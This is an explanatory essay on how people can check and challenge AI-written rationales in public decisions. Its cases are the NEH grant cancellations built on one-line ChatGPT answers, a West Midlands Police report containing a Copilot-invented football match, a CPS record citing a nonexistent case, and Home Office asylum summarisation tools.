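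Individual challenges also miss faults that have a small effect on each of many cases. *Porter* requires the challenger to show substantial prejudice, which a company with one duplicated complaint out of 14 may be unable to do. If the software double-counts siblings' complaints for every provider in the country, there may be no single case strong enough to expose the fault. Lyons and colleagues note that Australia has an ombudsman for such systemic problems, and suggest audits as the equivalent for algorithms.

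Administrative law mostly does not apply to private companies. A safety reviewer at an AI developer who receives a machine-written analysis of user conversations cannot go to court on the grounds that the rationale appeared after the decision or that the search was never tested. The same requirements would be just as useful to her, but her employer would have to adopt them voluntarily or a legislature would have to impose them.

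## One-line ChatGPT rationales for cancelling humanities grants

People can take a government body to court, and one American lawsuit has revealed in unusual detail how officials used reasons written by a language model. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Officials chose many of them with the help of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which supplied a one-line rationale for each.

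Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grantees sued over the cancellations in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon of a federal district court in New York held that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the people who made them had no legal power to do so. The government has appealed. The 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the prompt, many of ChatGPT's answers and the sworn testimony of the officials who used them.

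### From staff ratings to one list

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson normally has to wait for advice from a council of private citizens. Expert panels and staff assess each application first. The NEH almost never takes back a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there about twenty years, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

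In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad name for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically left out. His orders also targeted environmental justice, "gender ideology" and wasteful spending. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each grant's connection to DEI and the related subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

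Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up inside his executive office, then took over the review. Neither had previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Before their first meeting with NEH leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for what he called "Detection Codes", words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. According to a page about the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, the two men ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

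For each grant that staff had rated N/A, Fox then entered the short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the experts' assessments or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh thought the spreadsheet's descriptions were thorough enough.

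This prompt favored "Yes" because almost any humanities project has something to do with a culture, a community or an identity, and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection counted. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the loose wording is enough to explain most of the answers she quotes.

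The prompt also put the answer before the explanation. A language model writes text in order, with each word depending on the ones before it, so unless it first works through the question in hidden text, it writes "Yes" and then a reason that fits. The opinion does not identify the version of ChatGPT, so this may not have happened here, but the format made after-the-fact justification more likely.

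Fox was looking for more grants to cancel among those that staff had cleared. McMahon describes no similar search for grants that staff had wrongly rated "high". Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a case in which Fox had read a "Yes", disagreed with it and kept the grant. The process could therefore correct a mistaken "N/A" but not a mistaken "Yes".

Finally, Fox combined the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers in one list for the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a short "DEI Rationale". Fox had copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word, and nobody told McDonald where they came from. The lists of grants to cancel eventually had about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from Biden's presidency survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

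McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government cancelled because of a DEI label. She found that it cancelled the others, which had no such label, because the previous administration had awarded them. Disputing a DEI rationale would not have helped those grantees.

### Three rationales

The source for each rationale was the spreadsheet's description of the project. The link was the claim that the project related to DEI, and the conclusion was that the government should cancel the grant. The four questions from the care-home example (about sources, links, omissions and the final inference) expose different weaknesses in the rationales for three of the grants McMahon discusses.

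One project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", in a line ending with "#DEI", because the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes.

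The line accurately summarizes the source, but ChatGPT gave no connection between plastics and diversity, equity or inclusion. Anyone can see that gap without knowing the project, so an overseer has good grounds to challenge the line. (It is also 178 characters long, over the limit of 120, which suggests that nobody was checking the answers closely.) The line still doesn't show why ChatGPT answered "Yes", so an overseer who struck it out would not know how many other entries came from the same mistake.

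Another project aimed to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not in the Hebrew Bible. The work was highly technical and relied on multispectral imaging, which photographs damaged manuscripts at many wavelengths of light to make faded text legible. In one sentence, ChatGPT linked the project to DEI because the work promised insight into "Jewish thought".

This rationale does contain a link, but it holds only if any study of Jewish writing counts as DEI. A grantee could object that DEI is about how institutions treat people today, and an official could reply that ChatGPT was using a wider meaning. Because Fox had never defined the term, neither could prove the other wrong. The rationale also left out the imaging and reconstruction, so anyone who read only that line would not know what the grant paid for.

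The line also doesn't establish that the word "Jewish" made the difference. Elsewhere ChatGPT labelled an edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", so it might well have given Greek or Latin texts the same label as the Jewish ones, with a different excuse. One other entry is weak evidence, but a grantee who saw only their own rationale would not have been able to make this comparison.

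McMahon compares two other entries that received opposite answers. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because it would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, because "This initiative focuses on veterans." She treats this as a distinction based on race. But one programme was about veterans' history and the other about books, so a cleaner test would have been to delete "Chinese American" and run the prompt again. Even so, the comparison raises a serious suspicion that neither rationale would raise alone, and only an overseer with the whole list could make it.

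The third grant supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, including surveillance, detention and restrictions on their language and religion. ChatGPT labelled it DEI. McMahon does not quote the rationale, but infers that ChatGPT applied the label because the study concerned the threatened erasure of an ethnic and religious group.

If she is right, the link is defensible, because a study of a persecuted minority does, on a loose reading, relate "at all" to the inclusion of minorities. The conclusion that the grant should end is much weaker. Trump's order told agencies to end the federal government's own DEI programmes and grants, which is very different from cancelling research on repression by a foreign state. McMahon points out that US governments of both parties, including Trump's first administration, have condemned that repression. The prompt did not ask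 whether the grant should end, so ChatGPT had no occasion to raise any of this.

Throughout the list, the officials treated ChatGPT's answer to a question about subject matter as a decision about funding. Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. Any wrong label therefore seems to have mattered, but correcting it might not have saved the grant, since the government also cancelled hundreds of grants that had no DEI label.

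### The acting chairman's objection

McDonald was the overseer with the best claim to reject the list, because he ran the agency that had made the grants and, under its statute, the chairperson decides on them. He does not seem to have opposed the general aim, since he testified that "we wanted to start afresh" after the Biden years.

He objected more narrowly, emailing Fox on 1 April that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" wherever the "DEI Rationale" made clear that a project had no DEI component. He later explained that some rationales did not sufficiently support the label, particularly when they were based on so little information. He did not know at the time that a chatbot had written them. He testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for identifying grants to cancel.

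A one-line rationale was therefore enough to alert a knowledgeable reader. If the list had held only "Yes" and "No", McDonald would have had to go back to the descriptions to find a mistake. With the rationales, he could find some by reading down a column. But the test in his email could only catch entries like the plastics history, whose rationales were obviously wrong. It would miss a plausible rationale that misdescribed the project.

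When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him under oath, McDonald rejected several rationales, including some that sounded more plausible. One was for a project to make interactive digital versions of flap books, which have parts that the reader can lift. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said that this "mischaracterizes the grant". He saw no DEI component in a plan to align humanities courses with students' careers, or in the digitisation of African American newspapers from California. He also disagreed with the DEI label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction.

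These answers are weaker evidence of what he would have noticed on his own, because lawyers had picked out the entries for him and the cancellations were already the subject of a lawsuit. The email is better evidence because he sent it the day before Fox carried out most of the cancellations.

It had no effect on them. In the same message McDonald wrote, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox had told him the day before that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, that the claim was a tactic to speed things up, and that he and Fox had "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation. McDonald had little time to build a fuller case. At one minute per grant, reading a list of 1,400 would take more than 23 hours, and Fox was asking for a plan by the next morning.

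McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, because of the email and because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. If he was the decider, he let cancellations he had just called unjustified go out under his name. Either way, he had grounds for challenge, and a better rationale would not have helped him because the people he was writing to did not have to answer.

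The email became important later, as one of the main pieces of evidence that DOGE had made the decisions.

### What the grantees and the court received

The grantees were in a worse position than McDonald. Fox sent their notices from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The version McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the content of any project. It gives several reasons, including that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The historian of plastics could not dispute the supposed link to DEI, because nobody had disclosed it.

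The most specific reason in the notice was the accusation of non-compliance, but McMahon found that DOGE had not examined whether any grantee had broken the terms. A grantee who spent weeks proving compliance would have been answering a charge that played no part in the decision.

The court also struggled to get the real reasons. The government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete because it contained no explanation from the time of how officials had selected the grants. The record also lacked a shared spreadsheet that had been the central tool of the review, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of one of the two lawsuits that the court combined. In January 2026, nine months after the cancellations, the government produced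 about 3,700 more documents, which included the first material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT.

Some messages had disappeared because McDonald had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete them after a few days, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions. McMahon refused because they had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep evidence from them, and because they had won without the messages. Fox's spreadsheet paired ChatGPT's answers with the project descriptions in numbered rows. This crude record of provenance let the court compare each rationale with its source and with the rationales in nearby rows. It would have been far more useful in April 2025, when McDonald was trying to save grants and did not know that the prompt existed.

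### The ruling, the defence and the appeal

The plaintiffs won on three grounds. Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, so Fox and Cavanaugh's decisions were *ultra vires* (beyond their legal powers). The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants pay for scholars' own expression, not a government message, and the government had cancelled them because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration.

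The third ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. McMahon found that the keyword searches and rationales used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants. The rationales were direct evidence against the government. For the Colfax documentary, ChatGPT had written that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox answered "It's focused on a singular race" when asked why that made the film DEI.

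The government argued that the officials were lawfully carrying out the President's orders and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It said the cancellations served legitimate goals such as rewarding merit and reducing waste, and it relied on Supreme Court cases that allow the government to fund some activities and not others. McMahon accepted that a new administration can change its priorities for future grants. But in the cases the government cited, officials were applying limits that Congress had set. Congress had put no such limit on the NEH and had expressly told it to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

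The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Its lawyers said that Fox had used the tool only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". But Fox had read no applications and had apparently never overruled a "Yes". His description would be reasonable for software that directs an official to passages in an application, which the official then reads. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that AI-generated classifications the government adopts as part of its official actions are its own for constitutional purposes.

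Because of that holding, she did not have to decide whether the rationales reflected what had led ChatGPT to answer "Yes". The court had to establish why the officials cancelled the grants. The officials had adopted the rationales as their own, and Fox defended some of them under oath, so the text was good evidence of their reasons, however ChatGPT had reached its answers.

The plaintiffs had also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, a claim that the *State Farm* test governs. McMahon did not decide it. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, and winning on it would not have given the plaintiffs anything more.

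The decision therefore leaves open how good AI-written reasons must be. McMahon ridiculed several of the rationales, including one that treated a whaling museum as DEI because it planned an "inclusive" exhibit, but accurate and carefully argued rationales would have failed on the same constitutional grounds. When the government argued that the court would have to check each label separately, she replied that "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." If an agency with proper authority applied a lawful criterion through equally poor rationales, a court would have to decide how good the reasons must be. The plastics rationale seems unlikely to survive *State Farm*, because nothing in it connects the facts to the result. The outcome for the Uyghur grant is harder to predict, because it would depend on what the criterion was meant to cover.

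McMahon's December 2025 ruling on the incomplete record may be more useful to other overseers. She applied the *Chenery* rule, which bars an agency from defending a decision with reasons it supplies later, and the ordinary rule that a court reviewing an agency needs everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. Under the second rule, a prompt and its outputs belong in the record whenever they inform a decision, even if the final letter doesn't mention them.

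In her May ruling, McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She did not order it to pay the grants, which might require a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, and the NEH can still act against individual grants on lawful grounds. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026. On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees (the plaintiffs had asked for 15%). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The appeals court could uphold the result solely because DOGE lacked authority, which would preserve the grantees' victory without endorsing McMahon's view that officials are responsible for the AI classifications they adopt.

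## A police report with an invented football match

The spreadsheet in the NEH case let a court compare each rationale with the description behind it. West Midlands Police kept no comparable record for a report it wrote in October 2025, so inspectors had to work out where its statements came from. The report concerned a Europa League football match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club whose supporters the police wanted to keep away. It described an earlier match that never took place, and somebody in the force had got this claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

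The inspectors listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only the invented match to AI. Some of the others did more damage.

### The recommendation and the report

Birmingham City Council controlled attendance through the ground's safety certificate and took advice from a safety advisory group that included the police and councillors. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing, the police at first assumed in their planning that away supporters would come.

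On 1 October an officer held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's visit to Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was significant disorder. After that meeting and a review of official Dutch reports, the force changed its mind about the supporters. On 9 October the chair of the safety group asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", because the idea of no away fans had been challenged.

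Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined what the force told the group at each stage. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter to the Home Secretary, gave different verdicts on four communications:

| Date in October 2025 | What the force gave the group | Cooke's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Spoken briefing | Not materially inaccurate, apart from one officer's claim about the number of burning flags |
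| 10 | Letter to the chair | Some inaccurate statements, and a lack of balance about who did what in Amsterdam |
| 16 | Spoken briefing, with the recommendation to admit no away fans | Did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies or its lack of balance |
| 24 | Written report | Repeated the letter's inaccuracies and added others |

The group accepted the recommendation on 16 October, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day advising the club to give Maccabi no tickets. There was no written report yet. The force produced one because the Prime Minister and others publicly criticised the ban and the government pressed for other options. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and the chair asked the force to set out the information behind its risk assessment. He said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", but the ban stayed in place.

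The report can have underpinned only the decision to keep the ban, although the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), has said it underpinned the decision to ban the fans. Some of the errors may have had an earlier influence. Cooke thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they settled on their recommendation, even if nobody repeated them aloud on 16 October. This is plausible for the errors that were already in the letter of 10 October. Whether it also applies to the invented match depends on when somebody ran that search, which neither Cooke nor the MPs specify.

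The report looks like an after-the-fact justification, since the group had already acted when it requested the report. A body that genuinely reconsiders a decision may give new reasons, as the SEC could after *Chenery*. But the force was defending advice it had already given, under heavy public criticism, and the MPs thought the group had given it an opportunity to "further harden" its evidence. The request for a fuller explanation therefore produced a less accurate one, but it was in writing, so Dutch police, journalists and inspectors could check it against the facts.

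### Tracing eight statements to their sources

Cooke's team collected about 200 documents from the force, the council, national policing bodies and the Dutch police. They carried out 20 interviews, including with the chief constable, the safety group's chair and the Dutch commanders, and watched recordings of four senior police meetings and two safety group meetings.

Cooke then quoted each disputed statement word for word and compared it with the force's own records, the Dutch commanders' account or the official Dutch reports that the force had used in its planning. He agreed with the force that the match was high-risk and that the disorder in Amsterdam had been significant, so his objections were hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion about policing.

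The invented match is the simplest of the eight. The force stated in the report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Such a claim needs a link to a source showing that the match took place, and no such source existed. Anyone with a list of fixtures could refute the claim without seeing any police files.

The statement's origin was much harder to establish. The chief constable told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them that the statement came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The inspectors already knew the statement was false, but they also needed to know where it came from, because anything else from the same search would need checking too. They had to rely on the interviewee to tell them, since nothing in the report distinguished Copilot's output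 from the rest.

A second statement put the Dutch deployment at 5,000 officers over several days. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200 in Amsterdam. They also remembered telling the force that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Paris, for a match involving Israel's national team. If they were right, the figure was real but the force had linked it to the wrong event. The inspector in the care-home example faced the same kind of error when her software counted a complaint about a home the company no longer owned.

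The chief constable told MPs instead that the figure was a "professional assumption". No surviving record shows which account is correct. The chair of the safety group could still have questioned the figure without contacting anyone in the Netherlands, because the force's letter two weeks earlier had put the number at 2,000.

In the third example, the force wrote that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had been "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, confirmed this.

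In this case the source was genuine and about the right event, but the link reversed who did what. A quick check could easily miss this error, because a reader who looked up the source would find a person, a crowd and some water, and would notice the mistake only by checking who threw whom. The reversal also made evidence that the visiting fans were in danger look like evidence that they were dangerous.

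Most of the remaining five statements were exaggerations. The force turned a single report of an assault on a taxi driver into "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", and one officer's hearing loss into injuries to several officers. It described attacks on individuals in the city centre as attacks targeting Muslim communities. It also stated as fact that more than 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli army, a claim that Cooke said conflated several sources.

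Apart from the invented match, all the errors Cooke listed made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more responsible for it. Random errors would probably have included one or two in the other direction. Cooke concluded that the force had shown *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The pattern is stronger evidence of bias than any single error, though it is not conclusive, because he listed only some of the inaccuracies and people were less likely to complain about errors in the fans' favour. It was visible only after someone had checked the statements one by one.

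The same method exposed a weakness in the case against the force. In November 2025 *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report. This did not surprise Cooke, because only some of the material came from the meeting with the Dutch police. A critic who assumes the wrong source for a statement can refute a claim that nobody made.

The MPs attributed more of the errors to AI than Cooke did. They had seen confidential evidence indicating that some of the key claims about Amsterdam, including some in the letter of 10 October, also came from a Copilot query. They did not say exactly which claims these were. They quote the letter's figure of 2,000 officers, but that matches the force's own records of what the Dutch commanders told it, so it probably came from the meeting. The canal story could have come from a person or from Copilot. Comparing it with the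 Dutch reports would have exposed the error either way, while a ban on AI would have helped only if the story came from Copilot.

### Missing records and two denials

Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders said on 1 October. Nobody recorded the video meeting. The West Midlands officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. The email survives, but it contains his interpretation of the conversation, and the accuracy of that interpretation is disputed. The other documents and the interviewees' memories disagree. According to the force's records, the Dutch commanders reported about 2,000 officers, but the same commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200, and there is no way to tell who made the mistake.

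This was part of a wider problem. For several key documents, the inspectors received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time. Officers had instead written their records long after the events, when they could no longer be sure of the details.

The force had dedicated intelligence staff who might have caught some of the errors, but they had not checked all of the material in the report. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing it. The chair of the safety group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". He could not tell which paragraphs the intelligence staff had checked, so he could not treat the others with more suspicion.

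Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, twice gave MPs wrong information about the invented match. On 1 December 2025 he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he attributed it to a Google search instead. He told the MPs that he had a note on the subject, and that the force had "got to the bottom of" it and did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to the Home Affairs Committee to correct this, saying that he had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to the inspectors. He apologised and said he had honestly believed what he told the MPs.

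The MPs accepted that he had not intentionally misled them. They had evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him about AI a month before that. They criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

Asking whether a force used AI is a poor way to get this information, because senior officers may not know what their staff did and people can disagree about whether a search engine counts as AI. The MPs would have done better to ask for the query, the answer and the web page that supported the answer. If nobody could produce the page, the MPs would have had a reason to distrust the claim, whatever tool had produced it.

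Some overseers already had evidence they could have used to challenge the police. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner responsible for holding the chief constable to account, told the MPs on 1 December that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch official report that contradicted the force's account. He had not compared the two accounts statement by statement, as Cooke later did.

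### The MPs' conclusions and later investigations

The Home Affairs Committee published its report on 22 February 2026. It agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and found that the force had failed to do even basic checks on its information, including the false information from AI. It concluded that the force had shown bias in selecting evidence to justify the ban and had played down threats to the Maccabi fans from people in Birmingham. It saw no evidence of a conspiracy or of an antisemitic motive for the decision, but it could not rule out political pressure.

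The MPs also blamed the safety group. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, so the group could have scrutinised the force's account without secret intelligence. Instead, it accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The MPs acknowledged that such groups do not want to second-guess the experts who advise them and are poorly equipped to challenge evidence when a safety decision has wider political consequences. They asked the government to consider how far these groups should have the resources to challenge the evidence they receive.

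None of the committee's five recommendations mentions AI. This seems reasonable, since a force that compared its statements with their sources would have caught the invented match along with the other errors. But a general call for attention to detail does not explain how an officer should recognise an AI-generated claim once a colleague has pasted it into a document.

In August 2026 the IOPC said it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report failed to ensure its accuracy. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings, but the allegations suggest that the watchdog regards checking as the job of those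 who compile and approve a report, as well as of the person who runs the search.

Cooke's letter gave only preliminary views. He promised a final report that would also cover other police forces, but in May 2026 the Home Office's page for the inspection, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, still listed only the January letter.

### A non-existent precedent and the test of materiality

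An inspector can criticise an error without showing that it changed anything, but a challenger in court usually has to show that the error was material. English law makes this explicit for judicial review, where a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error.

*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which the High Court decided on 29 October 2026, shows how demanding this can be. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy with a serious sexual offence allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and compiled a written record of her decision. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the boy challenged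 it in the High Court.

The CPS disclosed the written record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a Court of Appeal decision from 2024. The boy's lawyers found that no such case existed. The prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The day after she signed it, the lawyers applied to add a new ground to their challenge. They argued that the principles in her record did not come from *R v JTB* either, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law.

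Disclosure worked well up to this point. A case citation is about as specific as grounds for challenge can be, and the lawyers applied for a new ground only nine days after receiving the record. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*), but their "firm answer" was that the error did not matter to the outcome of the challenge.

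The judges considered the principles separately from the citation that was supposed to support them. The boy's barrister accepted that the "real question" was whether the principles misstated the law or conflicted with CPS guidance. She conceded that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. Since the principles remained valid without *R v J*, the judges held the new ground unarguable. They considered two of the boy's other grounds in full but dismissed the challenge.

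*Chenery* turned out differently because the SEC had relied on a principle that the courts had never established. In *LYC* the case was invented, but the judges found nothing wrong with the principles. The barrister's concession made the judges' task easier. The barrister might have argued that a prosecutor with a choice to make could give a principle more weight if she believed the Court of Appeal had recently confirmed it. The judges would then have had to consider what this prosecutor would have decided if she had known that the case did not exist. That argument would probably still have been hard to win, because the challenger would have had to show that the citation affected a decision that also rested on other considerations.

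The judges did not explain how the false citation got into the record. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) points out that their judgment does not mention AI. *The Guardian* reported that it understood an internet search had returned an AI-generated summary containing the case, but the CPS confirmed only that the error came from internet research. If the newspaper is right, a prosecutor could have relied on AI while believing she was using an ordinary search engine. The CPS had already admitted citing AI-invented cases to the High Court in an extradition appeal earlier in the year. A court that finds an error immaterial has little reason to investigate its cause, so somebody else has to check whether the same thing is happening in other files.

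The approach in *LYC* suits legal citations better than factual claims. Judges can look up the law and decide whether a principle is correct even when it was badly cited, but they cannot check a claim about a crowd in Amsterdam that way. If the only source for such a claim does not exist, a court has no reason to believe the claim until somebody produces another source.

The invented match is probably immaterial to the West Midlands report. The sentence Cooke quoted names Maccabi's supposed last opponent in the UK and doesn't mention any trouble, so deleting it would barely weaken the case for a ban. Correcting the canal story would make much more difference, because the force's view of what happened in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for its recommendation, and in the corrected story, a Maccabi supporter is a victim.

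Even then, the group might have kept the ban. It had reached the same decision on 16 October after a briefing without the errors, although the errors may have influenced the commanders who recommended it. The force also had high-confidence intelligence of a call for some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. That could justify either keeping the fans away for their own safety or protecting them better, such as by separating them from home fans and local residents. Neither Cooke nor the MPs claim that an accurate report would have led to a different decision.

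The result also depends on whether the overseer tests the errors separately or together. Changing "several" injured officers to one would not alter anybody's view of the match, and the same could be true of the flags or the taxi drivers. An overseer who considered each correction alone could find almost all of them immaterial. Making all the corrections together would leave a much less alarming account of the Maccabi fans, which the safety group should have had when it reconsidered the ban.

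## Summaries and policy search in British asylum decisions

Most of the errors in the West Midlands report were false statements that somebody could check against another source. Omissions can also mislead, and they are a particular risk when software shortens long documents for busy officials. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise documents in asylum cases, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

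Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation commissioned from three barristers, describes how the Home Office decides asylum claims. An applicant has a screening interview and later a much fuller one about the reasons for the claim. A caseworker, who may never have met the applicant, then decides whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution. The caseworker considers what the applicant said and evidence about conditions in the applicant's country of origin, and the Home Office has an AI tool for each.

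### What the caseworker sees

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of the main interview, which can exceed 50 pages, in a short document that helps the caseworker get to know a case or return to it. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat window where a caseworker can ask, for example, whether the police in a certain country protect women from violent relatives. The tool finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and its responses to requests for country information, and writes an answer from them.

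Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search since July 2025, and all caseworkers have had the summaries since April 2026.

The tools differ in how easily a caseworker can check them. In the pilot, the interview summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) attributes this to the designers' wish to keep the tool simple, and adds that the designers could reconsider the choice later. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because of the missing references. It is unclear whether the live version has them. On 28 April 2026, the day after the launch, Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, told MPs only that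 it provides "a concise summary document" (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer).

In the pilot of the policy search, users reported that it supplied sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The barristers seem to have been mistaken in assuming that it had no links to its sources. A caseworker who doubts an answer about police protection can therefore open the country note, but one who doubts a sentence in an interview summary may have to search the whole transcript.

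### What the pilot tested

The Home Office tried the interview summaries in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two offices that were available to take part. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used summaries and 15 worked without them; in the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. For the policy search, which was tried in two other offices, 50 users logged 270 cases and 30 non-users logged 214.

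On average, caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search saved 37 minutes per case. In a survey after the first phase, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and the Home Office handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation does not report how many summaries the specialists checked, what standard they applied, or how many of the faults were inventions rather than omissions.

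All the other results describe summaries that had passed this check. They don't show how caseworkers would cope with bad summaries, because the specialists had removed those they found. The 23-minute saving also leaves out the time the specialists spent. If the removed summaries came mainly from long or confusing interviews, the test group was left with easier cases than the comparison group, which would account for some of the apparent saving.

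The evaluation also reports that 23% of users, six of the survey's 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. (The Home Office excluded the survey after the second phase because only six people replied.) This figure measures trust rather than errors. A caseworker can be confident in a wrong summary, and the six doubters may have been the most careful readers. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that one in two of the pilot's users had received wrong information from the tool. If so, the specialists missed many errors, but the published evaluation contains no such figure.

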